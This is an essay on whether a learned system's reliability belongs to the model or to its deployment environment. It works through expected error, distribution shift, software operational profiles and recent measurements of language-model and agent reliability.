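# Whether a learned system's reliability belongs to the model or to its deployment environment

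## What it means to call a learned system reliable

A reliable thing consistently does what people require of it. People expect this of brakes and witnesses, and now also of learned systems such as spam filters, chatbots and programs that read X-rays. A learned system's behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The fitting produces the model, and ordinary software feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs.

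The same model can be nearly always right in one place and often wrong in another. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the retinal photographs because they were taken in poor light. One could say that the model was never reliable, or that it was reliable in one setting and unreliable in the other. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ over what kind of property reliability is.

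### Cases, distributions and expected error

We can treat a model as a function f that takes an input x, such as the text of an email, and returns an answer f(x), such as "spam". Each input comes with a correct answer y, so a case is a pair (x, y). A distribution P assigns a probability to every possible case, and so describes how often each sort of case turns up.

Developers fit the model on cases from a training distribution and evaluate it on cases from a test distribution. These are usually the same distribution, because developers randomly hold back part of one dataset for testing. The deployment distribution describes how likely different inputs and conditions are in the place where the model is used (software engineers call this an operational profile). Splitting the data at random can't guarantee that the deployment distribution matches the other two. Freiesleben and Grote point out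 that it can also drift over time, and that the model's own predictions can change it, for example when loan applicants learn to game a credit model.

Now let L(f(x), y) be the loss, the cost of answering f(x) when the right answer is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of f on P is the average loss, with each case weighted by its probability:

R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(f(x), y), summed over all cases (x, y).

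With the zero-one loss, R is the probability that f is wrong about a case drawn from P, and 1 − R is the probability that it is right, which *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, defines as accuracy. R depends on both f and P, so nobody can work it out from f alone unless f has the same loss on every case. Whether reliability also depends on P is disputed.

In practice nobody has P written down, so developers estimate R from a test. Grote and colleagues explain when this works. If the model is fixed before the test cases are drawn from P, its success rate on those cases is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on P, and standard inequalities limit how far off the estimate is likely to be. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, says that the chance of a score on n test cases missing the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 1,000 cases and a margin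 of five percentage points, this bound is less than 1.4%.

This guarantee is strong, but its conditions are narrow. The test cases must play no part in choosing the model, so a strict developer can use a test set only once. The cases must also come from the distribution the developer cares about. If the developer deploys the model on a different distribution Q, the inequality still holds for P but implies nothing about Q.

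### Two clinics

Suppose two models, A and B, read scans for the same disease. A is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, while B is right on 80% of both. Common cases make up 90% of the scans in clinic 1 but only 20% in clinic 2, which is a referral centre.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 67% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

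A's accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% in clinic 1 and 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67% in clinic 2. If q is the share of common cases, A's accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35q, which equals B's 0.80 when q is 4/7. So A is more accurate than B only when common cases make up more than about 57% of the total.

Neither model changes between the clinics, and the example assumes that A is equally accurate on rare cases in both. Only the mix of common and rare cases differs, and that is enough to turn the better model into the worse one. A bigger test would not help by itself. Ten thousand scans from clinic 1 would give a more precise estimate of A's overall score there, 91.5%, but a developer who never sorted them into common and rare cases would have no warning of the 67%.

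Something similar happens with real images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a simulation in which researchers changed the mix of patients, for instance by keeping only images from patients with co-morbidities (illnesses besides the one in question), or only images of merely adequate quality. Performance dropped considerably in both subgroups. The researchers add that clinics may not routinely record either attribute, so a clinic may well not know its own q.

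### How a distribution can shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Researchers group shifts into three main types by what changes and what stays the same.

The two clinics differ by covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. A given scan calls for the same diagnosis at either clinic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simpler example, a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then run at night.

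In label shift, the frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, while the cases with a given answer look the same as before. The standard example is a change in disease prevalence, which *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* calls the most obvious difference between one clinical site and another. Suppose a detector catches 90% of patients with pneumonia and clears 90% of patients without it. Half of its alarms are correct in a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, but only one in twelve is correct where 1% have it.

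The detector gives the right answer for 90% of patients in both hospitals, so R is the same in both under the zero-one loss. If a missed pneumonia instead has a loss of ten and a false alarm a loss of one, R falls from 0.19 to 0.109. By that measure, the detector does better in the hospital where its alarms are less likely to be correct. How much a shift matters therefore depends on what counts as an error and how much weight each error gets.

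Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same input calls for a different answer. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis-alerting model in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alerts. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

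Real shifts are rarely this simple. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the Michigan failure to a change in the patient population, so the inputs changed as well as the relation between input and answer. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift, or only label shift, is too simple for common tasks of adapting a model to new data. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe a prostate-cancer model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men, then used on images from ordinary hospital scanners. Both the patients and the images change. Worse, the model may have learned to use image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

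A shift can also come from changes in record-keeping rather than in patients' bodies. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital, one set for each year from 2008 to 2019, and tested each set on every other year. The records fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital switched from one international system of diagnosis codes to its successor, and the switch coincided with a loss of performance. This is only an association, and the anonymised dates could be off by a year, but it suggests that clerical conventions are as much a part of a model's environment as patients' bodies are.

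### Reliability and its neighbours

People often use reliability interchangeably with related terms such as accuracy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, collects the official definitions. It defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions, and accuracy as closeness to the true values. An accuracy score on a test is therefore one piece of evidence about reliability, from one batch of cases on one occasion. NIST asks anyone who reports such a score to describe the test set and make it representative of expected use.

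Capability concerns what a system can do at all. Take an agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools, and suppose it succeeds at some task on 70% of attempts, independently each time. In five attempts it will succeed at least once with probability 99.8%, which is impressive capability. It will succeed all five times with probability 17%. (For such a system the average in R has to run over repeated attempts as well as over cases.)

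Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and overall reliability improved only slightly over a period in which accuracy rose considerably. To keep reliability separate from capability, they score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that fails all five runs gets the maximum score. They offer this as a working measure rather than a redefinition of reliability, and it suits their purpose. But consistency is only part of reliability in the ordinary sense, because an agent that dependably fails does not dependably perform as required.

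Robustness is how little performance changes over a declared set of changes in input or conditions. Freiesleben and Grote hold that a robustness claim must state what should stay stable, under changes to what, within what range, and with how much tolerance. In terms of expected error R, a model f is robust around P if R(f, Q) stays within some tolerance α of R(f, P) for every Q in the declared set. Model B is perfectly robust to changes in the mix of cases, and A is not. Yet choosing B over A for its robustness would raise clinic 1's error rate from 8.5% to 20%.

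Safety concerns harm. A system can fail constantly without hurting anyone, or fail rarely but cause terrible harm when it does. Even if the loss L included harm, R would still be an average, which can hide rare disasters. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

### Reliability in the theory of knowledge

In philosophy, Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. This theory holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Eyesight and memory meet this standard, but wishful thinking does not, even when it happens to produce a true belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left the required share of truths vague, though it can be less than 1 and should be well above one half. In 1973, David Armstrong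 had already compared beliefs to thermometers. He held that a belief that amounts to knowledge reliably indicates the truth, as a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature. The comparison suits models because a thermometer can be reliable without giving reasons for its reading, and models' inner workings are mostly obscure even to the people who train them. But the share of true beliefs depends on which cases are counted, and philosophers disagree about which to count. For example, a mercury thermometer that is excellent in a kitchen is useless at −45 °C because the mercury has frozen.

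### Three candidate answers

One view is that reliability is an intrinsic property of the model, or of the system built around it, and stays the same wherever the system is deployed. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar view. It scores a model from 0 to 1 on each of five qualities: accuracy on fresh data from the training distribution, robustness to distribution shift, resistance to adversarial inputs, calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate), and the ability to flag inputs outside its proper domain. The average is the model's "holistic reliability" on a task. The paper assesses more than 500 models this way and describes the qualities as "properties of the ML components themselves". On this view, A and B each have a reliability already, and using them in clinic 1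 or clinic 2 is a better or worse way of finding out what it is.

The relational view assigns reliability to a system and an environment together. On this view, A is 91.5% reliable in clinic 1 and 67% reliable in clinic 2, and there is no further fact about how reliable A is, just as there is no fact about how far away Lisbon is without a starting point. The words "under given conditions" in the official definition suggest this view, as does the form of R(f, P), which takes two arguments.

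The model may instead have a standing disposition whose success rate depends on the environment. A glass is fragile even while it sits unbroken in the cupboard, but how often such glasses break depends on how people handle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related distinction in reliabilism between reading a process's reliability as a frequency, which concerns the actual world, and as a propensity, which also takes in other possible worlds. On this view, A has the same tendency in every clinic, which is to be right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. The success rates of 91.5% and 67% result from applying that tendency to each clinic's patients.

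## Reliability as a probability of failure in a stated use

Software engineers adopted a version of the relational view decades before learned systems were common. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989), a Bell Labs introduction to the subject, calls reliability a "customer-oriented quality measure". The engineers' version is the most exact because it includes a formula that nobody can evaluate without first describing how people will use the program.

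### Demands, failures and frequencies

NIST defines reliability as an ability, and its definition covers any kind of equipment. According to *Software Reliability Theory*, the American standards body ANSI in 1991 instead defined software reliability as a number, the probability of failure-free operation "for a specified period of time in a specified environment".

Engineers describe the environment with an operational profile, which Musa (1993) defines in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. In practice, it is a list of the types of demand (occasions on which the system has to act) with the probability of each. Musa's (1999) list for a telephone system includes answered voice calls (18% of demands), unanswered voice calls (17%) and fax calls (15%).

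Some systems act only when a demand arrives, such as the protection system of a nuclear power station. For these, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum:

PFD = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)), summed over all demands x.

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x in the operational profile, and f(x) is the program's response. O is 1 if that response is a failure and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total probability of the demands on which the program fails. Safety standards count only dangerous failures, but the same sum works for any definition of failure. The sum is also the expected error R(f, P) under the zero-one loss, with the operational profile as P.

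Suppose a bug makes Musa's telephone system drop every fax call and nothing else. Its PFD is then 0.15. In an office that never receives a fax, the PFD of the same program is 0.

If demands are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − PFD)ⁿ. For software that runs continuously, engineers use a failure rate λ instead, and the chance of running for τ hours without a failure is e^(−λτ). At 0.1 failures an hour, that is about 90% for one hour and 37% for ten. Like the PFD, the rate depends on how the software is used. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) want engineers to specify both an operational profile and the failures that matter before they measure anything. For acceptance testing, they have the customer agree on the profile with the supplier and then draw test runs from it at random. Customers with different profiles can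 therefore get different figures for identical software.

### Faults that hardly anyone meets

One can count the faults in a program's code without considering its users, but the count is a poor guide to reliability. Ed Adams's study of IBM software shows why. He examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his data by the average number of years of use between failures from the same fault.

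| Years of use between failures | Share of faults | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each share of faults divided by the number of years, rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. The 5,000-year class contained about a third of the faults in each of the nine products (31.2% to 34.3%). If 5,000 customers ran a product all year, one such fault would cause about one failure among them. The two classes with the longest times between failures made up 61.6% of the faults but caused 2.9% of the failures. The two with the shortest times made up 1.4% of the faults and caused 53.7% of the failures.

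In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year fault lowers it by 0.2. A program with hundreds of rare faults can therefore be more reliable than a program with three common ones. *Software reliability* describes an experiment outside IBM in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and also found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely.

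A fault's failure rate also depends on use. The fault is in the code, but "once in 5,000 years" is an average over the way IBM's customers worked at the time. A customer whose nightly payroll run triggered the fault would see a failure every night. The table is good evidence that reliability depends on how often people trigger each fault, but it pools all customers, so it doesn't show how much this varied between them.

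### The argument from two users

The argument for the relational view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reliability of a system is the probability that it operates without failure.
2. That probability has no value until someone specifies how often each demand occurs.
3. Two users of the same program can make different demands, or make the same demands with different frequencies.
4. So the program alone does not fix its reliability.

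The argument does not apply to a program that, like model B in the two clinics, is equally dependable on every kind of demand. Cobb and Mills report that the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter had run for more than six years, with millions of users and no reported failures. If it had no faults, its PFD was zero whatever its users typed. The conclusion therefore holds only for programs that fail more often on some kinds of demand than on others. That covers nearly all learned systems, since developers rarely produce a model that makes no errors or errs equally often on every kind of demand.

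One could reject the argument by denying that reliability is a probability. The general definition calls it an ability, which could be a standing disposition like the fragility of a glass. Engineers can answer that a buyer wants to know how often the system will fail in her own work, and that she can't learn this from the disposition alone. This is a good reason to measure the probability, but it doesn't prove that the ordinary word "reliable" refers to it. Zhao's title calls reliability a property, but the paper's central claim is that reliability should be assessed "for specified users and conditions of use". Someone who considers reliability a disposition could accept that advice and still hold that the disposition is the same for every user.

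The second premise, that the probability needs a profile, is hard to avoid. Giving every possible demand the same weight still assumes a distribution, and a strange one. Most strings that someone could type into a chatbot are gibberish, so its score would depend mostly on its replies to gibberish. Using the worst case avoids choosing a distribution, but a deterministic program with one fault always fails on an input that triggers it, so its worst-case failure probability is 1. A program whose only fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use would therefore score the same as one that crashes every time.

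Randomness causes more trouble for this premise. A conventional program with fixed settings does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state, so the uncertainty about whether it will fail comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive and which of them trigger faults. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Let p(x) be the probability that it fails on the exact input x. This probability has a value whether or not anyone ever sends x, so it needs no operational profile. The profile comes in only when we average:

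PFD = Σ P(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

So the premise is true of a system's overall probability of failure but not of its probability of failure on one exact input. A defender of the dispositional view can say that p stays with the system wherever it is used, and that the PFD results when people use it. I think this is right about exact inputs, but almost nobody makes reliability claims about them.

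### One request, many wordings

An operational profile for a chatbot would have entries such as "asks why a bill has gone up", which covers the thousands of ways customers can ask that question. This grouping is harmless for some programs. A calculator that ignores spaces, for example, gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25". But a language model may answer one wording of a request well and another badly, even when a person would see no difference in meaning.

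Zhao therefore adds a second distribution inside each demand. Let K(w | d) be the probability that a user who makes demand d puts it in the concrete form w, which includes the wording and the formatting. The probability of failure on the demand is then

p(d) = Σ K(w | d) · p(w), summed over all forms w of the demand.

Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Suppose a model has a gap of that size on some demand, succeeding 90% of the time with a tidy format and 14% with a messy one. A user who sends the tidy format 95% of the time gets a success rate of 86.2%, while a user who sends each format half the time gets 52%. Both users make the same demand, so their operational profiles can be identical if the profiles record demands but not prompt formats.

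The 76-point difference Sclar reports is the largest the experiment found, and it comes from a 2023 model. Newer models may well vary less. Zhao also points out that such an experiment can't show how often formatting causes failures in use, because nobody has counted how often users send each format. The frequencies in K need separate evidence, such as records of how customers phrase and revise their requests. If the operational profile already lists different wordings as different demands, applying K as well would count the same variation twice.

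This weakens the dispositional reply, because the failure probability p(d) is also an average over a pattern of use. It depends on the system alone only when we specify the complete input, including the exact words, the earlier conversation and the system's settings. But few users will send the same complete input twice, so a customer who wants to know how dependable the system will be still has to average over a pattern of use.

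### Two reading tests

The third premise, that users differ, is plainly true, since a lawyer and a programmer ask a chatbot for different things. How much this matters depends on how much the system's performance varies across tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested this with four commercial language models. In their method, HIP-LLM, a model's reliability is R(n, π), the probability that it succeeds on all of the next n tasks when the tasks are drawn independently from an operational profile π. They estimate this from test results and a set of prior beliefs, and report a range of values rather than a single figure.

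Two of their four tests measured reading comprehension. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scores that were much closer together, at 90.0% and 84.0%.

When a user's tasks are a mixture of the two kinds, the overall success rate is a weighted average of the two scores, as it was for the two clinics. If GPT-4o gets nine BoolQ tasks for every RACE-H task, its success rate on a random task is 0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%. Its chance of five independent successes in a row is 0.873⁵, or about 51%. The table gives the same calculation for three mixtures, using the raw scores rather than the paper's bands.

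| BoolQ / RACE-H | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, five in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 87.3% | 50.8% | 89.4% | 57.1% |
| 50 / 50 | 73.1% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 49.8% |
| 10 / 90 | 58.8% | 7.0% | 84.6% | 43.3% |

Someone who uses GPT-4o mostly for BoolQ-style questions gets through five tasks without a failure about half the time, compared with one time in fourteen for someone who uses it mostly for RACE-H-style questions. With Sonnet 4.5, the same change of use makes a modest difference.

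The five-in-a-row figures also assume that the tasks arrive in random order. If a user with the 50/50 mixture spends whole days on BoolQ-style questions and whole days on RACE-H-style ones, GPT-4o's average success rate on a single task is still 73.1%. But its probability of completing five in a row is 62.1% on one type of day and 5.1% on the other, which averages 33.6% rather than 20.8%. An assessor may therefore need to know the order of the demands as well as what they are and how often they occur. Earlier tasks can also affect later ones through the model's memory, which HIP-LLM avoids by starting every task in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents that carry memory from task to task need a different kind of model.

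These results are weaker evidence about real users than they may look. The mixtures were illustrative, and nobody measured how people divide their work between the two kinds of question. The paper's default profile weights each test by its number of questions. GPT-4o's score of 55.2% is also odd, because the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% on the same test, yet the paper's description of its fitted curves ranks GPT-4o higher there. The low score may therefore reflect a problem with the test run rather than with GPT-4o. The arithmetic is sound for any model with two scores that far apart, but I wouldn't use these results to judge how good GPT-4o is at reading.

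### What counts as a failure

Two users with identical profiles can still disagree about which answers are failures. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models further trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, declines 20% and gets 10% wrong. A pharmacist who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may count a failure rate of 10%, while a company that runs an unattended help line may count the declined questions as failures too, for a rate of 30%.

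This objection is correct, but it makes reliability even less a property of the model alone. The probability now depends on the system, the profile and the user's requirements, just as expected error depended on the choice of loss. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept this and treat reliability as relative to a definition of failure and a scoring method, "rather than as an absolute, model-intrinsic property".

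Defining reliability as a probability of failure raises the question of who decides what counts as a failure. Chillarege (2024) complains that researchers defined failure too narrowly, often as the complete stoppage of a program, while ordinary users had many other frustrations with software. *Software Reliability Theory* defines it more broadly, as the user perceiving that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. Taken literally, though, this definition makes a chatbot perfectly reliable for anyone who never notices its mistakes. Participants in the Zhou study did overlook some of the models' errors, especially on difficult questions. Zhao lets users set the requirement but treats whether the system met it as a separate fact, which a user, an expert or an automated judge can get wrong. That seems right to me, since a patient can decide that she needs the correct dose without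 being able to tell whether she got it.

### Guessing the profile

A profile describes future use, so an engineer who writes one is partly guessing. A new product has no usage records, and privacy rules may prevent access to an existing product's records. People may also change how they use a system in response to its performance. A customer who finds that a model does badly on long passages may stop giving it those passages, which makes the model more reliable for that customer even though the model hasn't changed.

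The probability can still be defined when the future use is a guess, just as a definite number of people will board a train tomorrow even though we can only guess that number today. The guess limits how precise a claim anyone can make. If we know only that BoolQ-style questions will make up between 30% and 70% of the reading tasks, the success rate lies between 65.9% and 80.2% for GPT-4o and between 85.8% and 88.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Reporting such a range is more honest than picking one profile and hiding the choice.

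The uncertainty does count against a careless form of the relational view, which holds that attaching any profile to a score is enough. A benchmark already has such a profile in the proportions of different kinds of questions it contains. If those proportions match nobody's work, the resulting probability is well defined, but users cannot infer from it how often the system will fail for them.

### A claim about one billing service

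Zhao gives an example of a claim about one group of users. A company runs a language model that answers customers' questions about their bills. The model can read a restricted summary of the account and the company's policies, and it can recommend passing a case to a person, but it can't change anything in the account. The unit is one conversation about a billing dispute. A serious failure could be materially wrong advice, a leak of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is over. The company should accept a specific version of the service, for a specific customer population and a limited period, only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure.

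Suppose a test finds 12 serious failures in 670 independent and correctly judged conversations. The estimated failure rate is about 1.8%, with an upper limit of about 2.9% at 95% confidence. Because the upper limit is above 2.5%, the company should not accept the service on this evidence, though a larger test might show that the true rate is below 2.5%. All the numbers are hypothetical. Zhao's paper sets out a position and a research programme rather than a tested method. Zhao also co-authored the HIP-LLM study, so the two papers are not independent support for the relational view.

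A claim this specific doesn't apply to another company's customers, or even to the same customers when they ask about something other than a bill. It is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether this year's model is better than last year's, or to a buyer who doesn't yet know what she will use a model for. Zhao accepts that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. If every user needed a separate test, most people would never have a reliability figure.

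In practice, "user" here means a population with a stated pattern of use, and a company can choose how broad to make it. A broad population makes the claim useful to more people and gives the company more data, but it can also hide large differences between users. Suppose 90% of GPT-4o's users have the 90/10 mixture of reading tasks and 10% have the 10/90 mixture. If everyone sends the same number of tasks, the success rate is 87.3% for the larger group, 58.8% for the smaller group, and 84.5% overall. Someone in the smaller group who relied on the published overall rate would see more than two and a half times as many failures as they expected.

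## Reliability as a property of the system itself

A buyer who doesn't yet know how she will use a model wants a fact about it that will still hold next year, in another department. Defenders of the intrinsic view think such a fact exists, and that people refer to the same kind of fact when they call a colleague or a car reliable.

### The glass and the key

The best case for treating reliability as a property of the model starts from the fact that a thing can keep a disposition while its surroundings stop it from showing. A glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops the box, but it is still fragile, which is why someone packed it in foam. Philosophers say that the foam masks the fragility. The glass is a counterexample to the simplest definition of fragility, on which a thing is fragile if it would break when struck in its present surroundings. Similarly, a model might fail on most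 photographs from a badly lit clinic and still be reliable, because the poor lighting would mask its reliability without removing it.

A glass is fragile because of its material and shape. Any perfect duplicate of it would also be fragile, wherever it was, as long as the laws of nature were the same. Philosophers commonly test whether a property is intrinsic by asking whether perfect duplicates must share it. In *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), Jennifer McKitrick argued that some dispositions fail this test. For example, a key that can open a certain front door loses that power when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed.

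A defender of the intrinsic view can answer that the key keeps the power to open any lock of a certain shape. The power it lost was partly a fact about the door. "This model is reliable" can be ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the model gives the right answer on scans of a certain kind, which stays true wherever the model is used, or that it gives the right answer for our patients, which can suddenly become false when the patients change, as happened with Michigan's sepsis model during the pandemic.

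Calling something a mask also requires a standard for what conditions are proper. We count the foam as a mask because we already take fragility to be about what happens to an unprotected glass. Someone who counts poor light as a mask must already think that good light is the proper condition for the model, and staff at a clinic where all the photographs are dark have no reason to agree.

### What a system can do and what it does

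In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, and performance, her actual use of it, which includes slips due to distraction or a short memory. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A machine that fails a test may have the ability being tested but fail for another reason. For example, a model may do a sum correctly but write the answer in a format that the grading program rejects.

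Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by clicking and typing, can complete many more tasks at least once than they complete every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports ten attempts at each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5 in a harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

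A reliability claim has to count slips, which are failures on tasks a system is competent to do. Saying that the agent is competent at 78% of the tasks and that its failures on them are slips may fairly describe what it can do, but not how reliable it is. If every failure counts as a slip, then any system that has ever succeeded is competent, and a user learns nothing about whether to depend on it.

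A more careful approach infers a system's abilities from the whole pattern of its successes and failures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales covering various kinds of reasoning and knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and its scores on all the scales make up its ability profile. In tests with 15 language models, the demand ratings helped predict which individual questions a model would get right, including questions from benchmarks not used to fit the predictor.

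This is close to what the buyer wants. The abilities belong to the model and the demands belong to the task, so she could combine a published profile with ratings of her own tasks. Model A's separate success rates on common and rare cases are a crude profile with two entries.

The method assumes that a model does about equally well on tasks with the same demands. A model whose accuracy depends heavily on prompt format violates this assumption, unless one of the scales captures format. The profile also gives a separate chance of success for each sort of task, so the buyer still needs to know how often each sort comes up to work out how often the model will fail on her tasks.

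### Twelve measures of behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues judge an agent's reliability by how it behaves rather than by how often it succeeds. In *New Paper*, a post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare an agent to a coworker. We expect a reliable coworker to do the same job equally well today and tomorrow, cope when conditions aren't perfect, admit when she is unsure, and make mistakes that someone can fix. The researchers found versions of these four expectations in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They turned the expectations into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

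| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats and tool names change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
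| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how mild its violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average, over all T tasks, of the score for one task:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)², summed over all tasks t.

Here pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of their runs. One always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, so every task scores 1 and C is 1. The other succeeds on three runs out of five on every task, so every task scores (1.2 − 1)² and C is 0.04. A manager could give the first agent only the six tasks it can do, but she couldn't do that with the second, which fails equally often on every task.

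The formula compares only success and failure, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. It also slightly overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because chance alone often produces four or five results of the same kind.

The robustness measures are ratios:

R = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under ordinary conditions, with a maximum of 1.

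The team publishes its results on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). According to HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% on simulated airline customer-service tasks. Its robustness to changed data formats and tool names was 0.894, so its accuracy under those changes was about 0.894 × 60.3% = 53.9%.

The ratio can be misleading because a weak agent can still score well on it. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of only 20.5% for Anthropic's small model from early 2024, but a ratio of 0.938, which implies an accuracy of about 19.2% under the changed conditions. By this measure, Claude 3 Haiku is more robust than GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 succeeds nearly three times as often in the changed environment.

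### Reliability and accuracy over two years

The 15 agents used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Rabanser and colleagues took their general-assistance tasks from GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. For customer service, they used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they also mention differences in difficulty and evaluation procedure.

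On GAIA, agents with very different accuracy can have the same reliability scores. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent answered 25.7% of the questions correctly and another 76.2%, and both have an overall reliability of 0.82. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, and the most accurate, at 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

Reliability scores have risen more slowly than accuracy partly because the scales differ. An agent can be wrong most of the time and still score well on consistency and robustness, so reliability starts high and has less room to rise. From the least to the most accurate agent on GAIA, accuracy rises from 12.9% to 79.2%, closing about 76% of the gap to a perfect score. Reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.84, closing about 48%. This compares two agents rather than two dates, but it suggests that reliability lags behind accuracy, though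 by less than the raw scores imply.

Some dimensions of reliability also improved more than others. Newer models' confidence matches their overall success rate much better than older models' did. But on GAIA, their confidence is no better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and in some recent models it is worse. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

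Rabanser and colleagues accept that a separate reliability score would be redundant for an agent that always succeeds, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. In the post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

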